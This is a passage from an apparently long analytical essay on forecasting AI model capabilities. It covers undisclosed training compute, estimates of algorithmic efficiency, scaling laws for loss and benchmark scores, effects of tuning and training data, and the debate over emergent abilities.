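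Suppose a forecaster before GPT-5 had an equation that predicted scores from training compute alone. Assuming the usual hundredfold increase in compute would have been badly wrong, but the forecast that GPT-5 would be better might still have been right. If OpenAI had disclosed the true figure, the same equation would have predicted a worse model than GPT-4.5. Knowing the true figure could therefore have made the forecast worse, because the equation also left out post-training.

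GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, or growth of less than 1.6x a year. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 5x a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would run out of easy gains from post-training. Unless OpenAI publishes the figures, outsiders can check that prediction only against another estimate.

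### How fast efficiency improves

A developer can look up how much compute it used, but even it can only estimate algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate this by working out how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one, and their results range widely.

The standard study, by Ho and colleagues (2024), found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about 3x a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of about 6x, with a range from 1x (no improvement) to 50x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives 16x to 60x.

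The difference matters for policy as well as for forecasts. At 3x a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million next year if the price of computing stayed the same. At 60x, it would cost less than $2 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses the worrying possibility that soon after the best models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will be able to afford to train such models themselves. Whether that is realistic depends on which rate is right.

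Much of the gap between 3x and 60x comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pre-training. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, which improved greatly in those years. MIRI also measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers know what is possible and can train on text written by a larger model. Leaving out the larger model's compute makes the smaller one look more efficient than it is.

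Missing data explain another part. MIRI's models come from years in which developers were disclosing less, and errors in compute estimates have a large effect over so short a period. Suppose two models released two years apart get the same score, the first with an estimated 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the second with an estimated 4 × 10^23. The compute needed for that score fell 100-fold, or 10x a year. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true fall could be anywhere from 11-fold to 900-fold, or 3.3x to 30x a year. Over the eleven years that Ho and colleagues studied, the same errors would change the yearly figure by only about 20% either way.

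So disclosure would narrow MIRI's range, and probably Epoch AI's, but it would not make all the estimates agree. A LessWrong commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score might be falling by something like 16x to 26x a year, but still thought this overstated catch-up progress in algorithms. That disagreement is about what the number represents, so an exact compute figure for every model would not resolve it.

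The best estimate to use depends on the question. MIRI's is closer to what a government needs to predict when smaller developers will match today's best models. For the next frontier model, a catch-up rate is probably too high, while the 3x from Ho and colleagues may be too low because it leaves out post-training.

### Forecasting with values missing

The most cautious way to handle a missing value is to calculate the forecast at the lowest and highest values it could have. This follows Manski's approach of concluding only what the data and weak assumptions support. Effective compute, for example, can be forecast this way because it is the product of training compute and efficiency. If training compute stays flat or grows up to 5x in the next year, and efficiency grows between 3x and 60x, then effective compute will grow between 3x (1 × 3) and 300x (5 × 60). If the same limits hold for a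 second year, the range over both years is 9x to 90,000x.

The lower limit of 3x may be too high, because training compute can fall from one model to the next, as it probably did with GPT-5, and the low end of Epoch AI's range allows for no gain in efficiency. The upper limit of 300x is generous for a frontier model because it uses MIRI's catch-up rate. Better information about efficiency could narrow the range more than better information about compute, since efficiency contributes a factor of 20 to the hundredfold range and compute a factor of 5. The bound doesn't imply that the middle of the range is more likely than the ends. The range is narrow enough for a government that would act the same way at 3x and at 300x, but not for one that would act only above 10x.

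Someone who is willing to give probabilities to the missing values can do better with multiple imputation, a method Rubin developed. The forecaster fills the gap several times with values drawn from a plausible distribution, makes a forecast from each, and combines them. The variance of the combined forecast is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where m is the number of fillings, W is the average variance of the separate forecasts, and B is the variance between them. Suppose five plausible values for a model's compute lead to forecast scores of 40, 46, 50, 54 and 60, each with a standard error of 3 points. The combined forecast is 50. W is 9 and B is 58, so T is about 79 and the standard error is about 9 points. A forecaster who filled in a single best guess would have reported 50 with an error of 3.

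If the forecaster draws the plausible values from models whose compute is public, those values will be too low when the developers of the largest models don't disclose theirs. Epoch AI instead used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a study of trends in China. But using such estimates to study how scores depend on compute would be circular, and Epoch AI tells users of its database to leave them out of that work. Estimates from scores can also be too high. GPT-5's good scores came partly from post-training, so a curve fitted to older models would probably have assigned it more compute than GPT-4.5.

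Outsiders can use a site's power capacity to estimate how many chips it could run. For an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, Epoch AI starts with 700 watts, then multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. The total is about 1,380 watts per chip, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 H100s. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes uses the operations per watt of the chips it considers most likely.

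Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, drawing on an outside estimate and satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Multiplying the low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the high figures gives 16.5 million, which is 4.6 times as many. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so if the two errors are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both true values lie below their low figures. Sampling the two values independently would therefore give a narrower 10th-to-90th percentile range than multiplying the extremes.

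Power and chips are also visible before a training run begins, so they are useful for early forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. A site's capacity limits what a developer could do there, but outsiders can't tell from it what the developer will do, because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use for all these purposes.

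Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates instead of training compute to forecast how well AI agents would do, because developers no longer published compute figures for most frontier models. In tests on past models, they predicted a general measure of ability and converted it to benchmark scores. The typical error for the best models was about 8 points when they started from the release date and about 10 when they started from compute, though they warn that the comparison included few models. The release date stands in for both compute and efficiency, so the method works as long as their combined effect keeps growing at its usual pace, but the date can't show whether that pace has changed.

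### Laws that require disclosure

Governments can also require developers to disclose the missing values. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record their training compute, give that record to the European AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the training content. A California law, AB 2013, has required summaries of training data since January 2026. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published theirs by the deadline, in varying depth, and that xAI challenged the law in court. Another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, but not training compute. Their assessments of the risks from internal use go to a state agency.

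The new rules help regulators more than independent forecasters. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that under recent laws and voluntary commitments, information increasingly goes to recipients privately. Voluntary commitments have not helped forecasters much either. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models score slightly higher in Wan and colleagues' assessment, but mostly because they disclose more about matters such as usage policies, which don't help predict capabilities.

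The rules also apply mainly when a developer releases a model, which is too late for a forecast made before training. A law requiring developers to announce the compute of their next training run would help more. In the example above, it would narrow the range for growth in effective compute from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. The remaining uncertainty comes from next year's efficiency gain, which developers could not disclose because they would not know it either.

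## From training compute to test scores

Even if a developer announced the compute of its next training run, a forecaster would still have to estimate the model's loss from that figure, and its test scores from the loss. Researchers broadly agree on an equation for the first step, but they have several for the second and disagree about how often any of them works.

### How errors grow with distance

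The simplest form of the loss law uses compute alone:

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. C is the planned run's compute as a multiple of the compute used in the largest run the forecaster already has, so A is that earlier run's excess loss, meaning its loss above the floor. The exponent α sets how fast the excess shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the same curve for GPT-4, using different letters. Lourie and colleagues show that the longer equation, with separate terms for model size and data, reduces to this one if the developer always divides compute optimally between the two.

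Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(L − L∞) = ln A − α·ln C

If the forecaster's α is wrong by δ, the logarithm of the excess loss will be wrong by δ·ln C, so the error grows with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated, as Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Suppose α has a standard error of 0.005 and the planned run is a thousand times larger than any so far. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so if α is off by one standard error, the predicted excess loss changes by about 3.5%. Over OpenAI's ten-thousandfold step, it would change by 4.7%. If the floor is 1.7 and the excess is 0.3, a 3.5% error in the excess changes the total loss of 2.0 by only about 0.01.

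This is parameter uncertainty, which more data of the same kind reduces. Four times as many independent runs would roughly halve the standard error. But the 3.5% figure assumes that the law continues to hold and that the forecaster knows A and L∞ exactly.

The same error matters far more when a forecaster uses the equation in reverse, to estimate how much compute a given loss requires. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about a million times as much if α is 0.05, about 300,000 if it is 0.055, and nearly 5 million if it is 0.045. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss of a planned run quite well and still have little idea when developers will reach some lower loss.

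The floor is harder to estimate than the exponent, because small runs are a long way above it. Here are two laws with different floors, with compute measured this time as a multiple of the smallest run:

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 1.6, A = 1.4, α = 0.100 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.48 | 2.04 | 1.60 |
| Floor 1.8, A = 1.2, α = 0.122 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.80 |

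Between 1 and 100, the two curves differ by at most about 0.006. At a thousand times the compute of the largest run, they differ by 0.05, and the gap eventually reaches 0.2. A forecaster with somewhat noisy results from the first three runs could not choose between them.

Lourie and colleagues found this problem in real training runs. They fitted the law several times to independent samples, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimated floors varied greatly from sample to sample. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the loss starts to level off, at which point there is much less left to forecast.

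Uncertainty about the floor can leave it unclear which of two designs will do better at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Layers that rescale the network's internal signals come before each main block in one version ("pre-norm") and after it in the other ("post-norm"). They fitted a law to each design at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some size beyond those tested when each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they shared one. Both assumptions predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the check didn't show which assumption was right. The researchers favoured pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the data, where the fitted laws are most reliable.

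### Scaling laws hidden by poor tuning

Before training a model, engineers choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The law that Lourie and colleagues found in very small models emerged gradually as the number of combinations of these settings increased. With 4 combinations it was invisible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to show it. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. The law from 256 combinations was accurate even for a model of 268 million parameters, about eight times as large as any used in the fit.

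Other choices mattered less. The researchers tried six ways of counting a model's parameters, a subject of frequent debate, and all six gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. The share of randomly chosen settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. A forecaster who tries only four settings will tend to overstate the loss of small models more than that of large ones. The fitted curve will then probably fall too steeply, making the forecast for a much larger model too optimistic.

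Lourie and colleagues estimate that after M random tries, the remaining gap from the best loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Doubling the number of tries reduces the gap by about 30% if γ is 4, and by 75% if γ is 1, as it was for their larger models. The models that need the most tries also take the least compute to train. They estimate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

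The missing data were easy to overlook because the table of results had no blanks. Forecasters had recorded a loss for every small model, but not the loss it could have reached with good settings. The same kind of problem contributed to a well-known dispute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should increase model size much faster than training data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, later work traced the disagreement to differences in method, including tuning and how each group counted parameters. In the meantime, developers had trained several large models on too little text.

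### How wrong answers enter the score

Better tuning gives a better forecast of loss, but it doesn't solve the problem of forecasting multiple-choice scores, which depend on something the loss does not measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues traced in 2024 how this happens. They used five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with sizes from 70 million to 13 billion parameters. Most of these families included checkpoints, copies that the developers had saved at various points during training, so the researchers could compare many levels of compute within a family. They tested the models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks of comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge. For each question and each family, they then measured how closely the score followed compute at successive stages of the scoring:

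1. The model assigns a log-likelihood to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Exponentiating this gives the probability of the correct answer.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. If the correct answer has the largest share, accuracy is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Turning log-likelihoods into probabilities did not affect the rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. But dividing each probability by the total for the listed options left only about 40% of questions above 0.75. With accuracy, the share fell further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

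The log-likelihood of the correct answer can improve while accuracy falls. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong answers 0.01. The correct answer has 40% of the total, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04, but it also gives one wrong answer 0.06 and the other two 0.01 each. The correct answer's share falls to 33%, and the larger model gets the question wrong, so accuracy drops from 1 to 0.

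In the equation y = f(x, z; θ) + e, the probabilities of the wrong answers are a missing variable, z. Here f is the scoring rule, which is public and exact, so it is not the source of the uncertainty. A forecaster who extrapolates only the probability of the correct answer omits the other probabilities the rule uses, and more data on the correct answer would not supply them.

Anyone with access to an existing model can measure the missing variable, which is the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer. The forecaster then has to predict how those probabilities change with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they usually rise along with the probability of the correct answer, so it may be possible to fit a law to them. But among questions with the same probability for the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open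 whether anyone could extrapolate it accurately. Predicting an average over the whole benchmark would not be enough, because a model gets a question wrong when a particular wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.

Marking answers as simply right or wrong throws away information and makes scores harder to predict, since accuracy followed compute less closely than the correct answer's share did. But this is only part of the problem, because the drop from 90% to 40% comes before any answer is marked. The researchers also tried a finer score, the Brier score, which varies continuously and measures how far all the shares are from the ideal of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. It followed compute about as poorly as the shares themselves.

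It is less clear how much the result matters for a benchmark's average score. The correlations are for single questions, and an average over thousands of questions may be smoother. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that changes in the wrong answers do not cancel out, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another may or may not change the score on a question, depending on how close each was to the correct one. They also cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks. So averaging probably helps, but a forecaster who cares about one benchmark cannot rely on it.

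### Tests without listed answers

Many of the abilities that developers and governments care about, such as writing software, are tested by having the model produce its own answer. These tests have no listed wrong answers to compete with the correct one. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores on a test of this kind.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how far such forecasts can reach. They used Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Their measure was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They extended OpenAI's equation by adding a floor:

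−log(pass-at-k) = E + B·C^(−α)

To test the equation, they fitted it to models trained with less compute and predicted the result of the model trained with the most, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On GSM8K with one attempt or a hundred, the forecasts were reliable if the fit included a model within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The typical error was then about 10% of the quantity on the left of the equation. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include a model within a factor of about 30. When they used only models below these compute levels, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

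OpenAI successfully extrapolated its programming scores over a factor of 1,000 in training compute, after sorting the problems by difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this kind of sorting may help, though they did not test it.

An equation with separate terms for model size and training data fitted the existing results more closely than the equation with compute alone, but did not predict the model with the most training compute much better. The fitted floors suggest one reason to distrust long extrapolations. For the smallest number of attempts, the floor was about 2 in the compute-only equation and 3.87 in the equation with separate terms. If the logarithms are natural, a floor of 2 means that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above about 14%, and a floor of 3.87 lowers that limit to about 2%. In theory, the two floors should be the same if developers divide compute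 optimally between model size and data. Later models, with other training data and post-training, solve most GSM8K problems, so neither limit applied beyond models like Pythia.

A third equation used the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution. On GSM8K, its constants changed little even when the researchers fitted it to models with about one hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On MATH, its exponent was stable over only about a factor of 100 in compute. Its forecasts were no more accurate overall than those of the other equations. A developer using it before training a model would also need to forecast the probability that the model will assign to the reference solution.

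Missing records also restricted Schaeffer and colleagues' study of equations. They used only Pythia because, as far as they knew, no other public model family had enough checkpoints, a wide enough range of compute and known amounts of training data. For instance, they could not use Qwen 3 or Llama 3, which lacked either enough checkpoints or published token counts for each model.

### How often a simple law fits

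Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common well-behaved tasks are. They re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a large set of models. For each task they looked for a relation of the form

score = a·exp(c × loss) + b

This law is called linear because the score forms a straight line when plotted against the exponential term. It described 18 of the 46 tasks well, or 39%. The other 28 fell into five groups. On some tasks, models got worse as their loss improved, and on others they got better and then worse, or the reverse. Some results were too noisy to fit well, and some showed no trend. The last group, which the researchers call "breakthrough" tasks, followed an S-shaped curve.

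The 39% figure depends on judgement. The researchers sorted the tasks into groups and published the plots, but they gave no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else could get a different total from the same plots. They also counted every S-shaped curve as a failure of the linear law, although S-curves are regular and a forecaster might be able to use them. The figure is the share of tasks on which the law fits existing results, not the share of forecasts that would come true.

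Their evidence on changes of set-up is more worrying for forecasters. They compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's project but rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's, which had used fewer answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in Gadre's project but not in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered a narrower range of losses, too narrow to show it.

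Even the choice of text used to measure loss affected the results. When the researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on RedPajama, a public collection of text, appeared to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

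These failures have different causes. The number of answer options is a missing variable only until someone records it, while the BoolQ result required models with a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out another benchmark, SIQA, because an earlier version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct. Better data would make some irregular tasks look regular, but nobody knows how many of the 28. The researchers accept that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties, and describe scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice".

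*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* is the closest thing to a published reply. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites it for the finding that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions, which allows reliable extrapolation. This is compatible with what Lourie, Hu and Cho found, because a developer that keeps its data, training method and tests the same may get a simple power law, while an outsider who combines results from several projects may not. The disagreement is then mostly about how often forecasters will have controlled conditions. Frontier developers change their methods between generations, so a law from the last generation may not apply to the next.

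Hu and colleagues argue that the average loss hides useful information about individual tokens, which would make that information a missing variable. They also argue that no simple family of equations fits every task, which is structural uncertainty. They therefore train a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens, instead of fitting a single formula. Its average error over 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, 44% less than that of the usual S-shaped laws.

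That comparison implies that the S-shaped laws are off by about 3.6 points on average, which is good enough for many purposes. But errors on a few of the 66 tasks could still be large, so a government worried about one dangerous capability can't rely on the average. The network also learns from past models, so its success does not show that it would work on a model trained in a new way.

### When the training data change

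Forecasters would need fewer separate laws if equal loss always meant equal ability. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when this is true, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They fitted a curve relating a model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions:

test loss ≈ K·(general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the two floors, and K and κ are constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in or the optimiser settings made almost no difference. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design, had only a small effect, but changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

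The results for three Llama models of the same size, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, show how much data can matter:

| Training data | General loss | Test loss, five benchmarks | Test loss, MMLU | Test loss, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had the same average loss on general text as the model trained on C4, but their average test losses differed by 0.74. The model trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text, yet did worse on the benchmarks than the FineWeb-Edu model. MMLU, which tests 57 subjects, accounts for most of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the C4 model was slightly better.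 So the effect of a change in training data depends heavily on the test.

A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an average test loss of 3.88, against 4.04 for Llama, although its general loss was slightly higher. Equal loss on the same data therefore gives similar but not identical results. Data cannot explain some exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on later tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention a training method that adds layers gradually and changes how loss translates into accuracy.

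Test loss also differs from a score because it measures only the probability of the correct answer and leaves out the wrong answers. One Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, even though its test loss followed the fitted curve. Lourie and colleagues did look at accuracy on a few easy benchmarks, and found that pre-norm and post-norm models with the same loss scored about the same, but all of those models were very small.

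Because of differences in training data, a forecast can predict a model's loss exactly and still get its test score wrong. The independent forecaster who predicted GPT-4's MMLU score converted loss to score with a line fitted to earlier models. This assumed that OpenAI's training data would not change the relationship between loss and score, but data can matter a great deal on MMLU.

A developer can check for this by training small models on its new data. Because model size hardly affects the curve, these models should show roughly how general loss will translate into test loss. The developer would still have to predict accuracy from test loss. Lourie and colleagues warn that once the data change, loss no longer indicates ability, and small experiments then have limited power to predict how large models will perform.

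The training data are also a missing value for outsiders. If they had the data, they could run the same small experiments. They would need the text itself, because researchers have no general equation for converting a description of the text into a curve. The summaries that European and Californian law require do not include the text.

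## Sudden changes that earlier data do not show

A developer could know its training data exactly, tune its small models well and still fail to predict an ability that none of those models has. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute grows, the score on such an ability stays near the level of random guessing and then rises well above it.

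"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers when trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but they needed about 3 × 10^23 for four or five digits. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

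People can easily misread scores that stay flat as models grow, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it clearly beat chance, which anyone who had accepted that explanation would not have expected.

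### Jumps created by the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create many of these jumps by the way they score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the score counts only answers that are right throughout, then roughly

accuracy ≈ p^L

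The approximation treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps. For a sum with a five-digit answer and one token per digit, it gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers entirely right | 0.2% | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row improves steadily, while the middle row looks like a sudden gain. A short test makes the gain look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the first model would most likely score zero, and a forecaster would conclude that it could not add at all.

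"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in performance could come from how models are scored, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when the score counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers. Under the strict scoring, but with many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, the other only if the right option has the highest probability. A few jumps would probably also appear by chance, because roughly 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations to search.

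In cases like these, the forecaster was missing data. Somebody who had recorded p for the small models and extrapolated it could have calculated when perfect answers would become common. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 when it extrapolated the logarithm of pass rates. A user who needs the whole sum to be right still sees a sudden jump, even if it was predicted.

Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling while their scores were still close to chance. But they noted that this did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise.

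### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a score based on probabilities.

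Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had found the opposite with the Brier score. When they applied it to BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared. The tasks and models were different, so both results can be right. The Brier score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, which makes it continuous but not necessarily predictable.

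The two sides disagree less than people often suppose. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but wrote that they were not ruling out such abilities in language models. Some later writers have also drawn more from the 92% figure than it supports. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' paper for the claim that 8% of the BIG-Bench cases stay emergent. The original analysis found only that those cases appeared under other scoring rules, some of which are also sharp.

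In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Two findings have held up. A jump in a strict score is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability, and a smooth score sometimes jumps as well. Forecasters therefore have to check each task with finer scoring and a longer test, and they have no general rule for predicting the result.

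The word "emergent" also has a simpler problem, which is that whether it applies to an ability depends partly on which models people have tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an imaginary world in which people had only ever used large models. Every ability would be present from the start, and nobody would know how small models performed.

### An equation with breaks

If some jumps are real, an ordinary scaling law cannot describe them, because on logarithmic axes its slope above the floor never changes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation whose slope can change:

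y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a result such as an error rate, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as compute or the amount of data. The symbol ∏ means that the brackets for all the breaks, from i = 1 to n, are multiplied together. The constants are:

- n, the number of breaks. With n = 0 the equation is the ordinary scaling law.
- a, the limit that y approaches however large x becomes.
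- b, which moves the whole curve up or down on logarithmic axes.
- c₀, the slope before the first break. It is zero if the models start out guessing at random.
- cᵢ, the change in slope at break i.
- dᵢ, the value of x at which break i happens.
- fᵢ, how gradual the break is. The smaller the value, the sharper the break.

The parameter f may matter most to a forecaster. As an example, two curves each have one break at x = 1,000, with a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1. An error of 1 means the model gets everything wrong.

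| x | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, gradual break (f = 1) | 0.909 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| Error, sharp break (f = 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.9999 | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

The two curves end in nearly the same place. A model a tenth of the way there has improved by 9% if the break is gradual, but if the break is sharp, even a model halfway there has improved by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If scores vary by one percentage point between training runs, a developer would need about 10,000 runs at that halfway size just to make the standard error as small as the improvement.

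With enough breaks, the equation can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to past results proves little about how well it forecasts. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on results they had held out. It extrapolated better than four simpler equations on 75% of their language tasks and 69% of their image tasks. However, they usually fitted it to points on both sides of a break or right next to one. Their results are good evidence that a forecaster can extend a curve whose slope has begun to change, but weaker evidence that a forecaster can predict a change before it begins.

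Researchers found the limit in an experiment on four-digit addition. They trained transformers on data sets of different sizes and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The equation predicted the sharp improvement only if the fit included some runs with at least 720 training examples.

Loss curves can bend as well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the loss of recent language models with the sum of two power laws above a shared floor, instead of the usual single power law. This kind of bend is gradual, and a forecaster can look for it. Zhao and Ren recommend checking, before paying for a larger run, whether the errors of a fitted curve drift in one direction. This check can reveal a slope that has started to change, but the errors before the sharp break in the table would show no drift.

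The uncertainty that forecasters report usually leaves out the possibility of sudden changes. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods produce a single best curve. Even a forecaster who adds a margin of error to each of the curve's constants still assumes a particular number of breaks.

### More variables and a better equation

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the equation to several inputs that change at once, including model size, the amount of data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. They start from an inequality in information theory:

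H(Y | X₁, …, Xₘ) ≤ H(Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The left side is the average uncertainty about the result Y for somebody who knows the inputs X₁ to Xₘ, and the right side is the uncertainty for somebody who knows none of them. Adding an input never raises the left side. The researchers argue that a forecaster would need every input that affects Y, and a complete model of how Y depends on them, to get the left side as low as possible.

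The argument covers both missing data and structural uncertainty. Finding the inputs fills in the missing variables and values, and finding the model shows how the inputs relate to the outcome. Any remaining uncertainty is chance variation.

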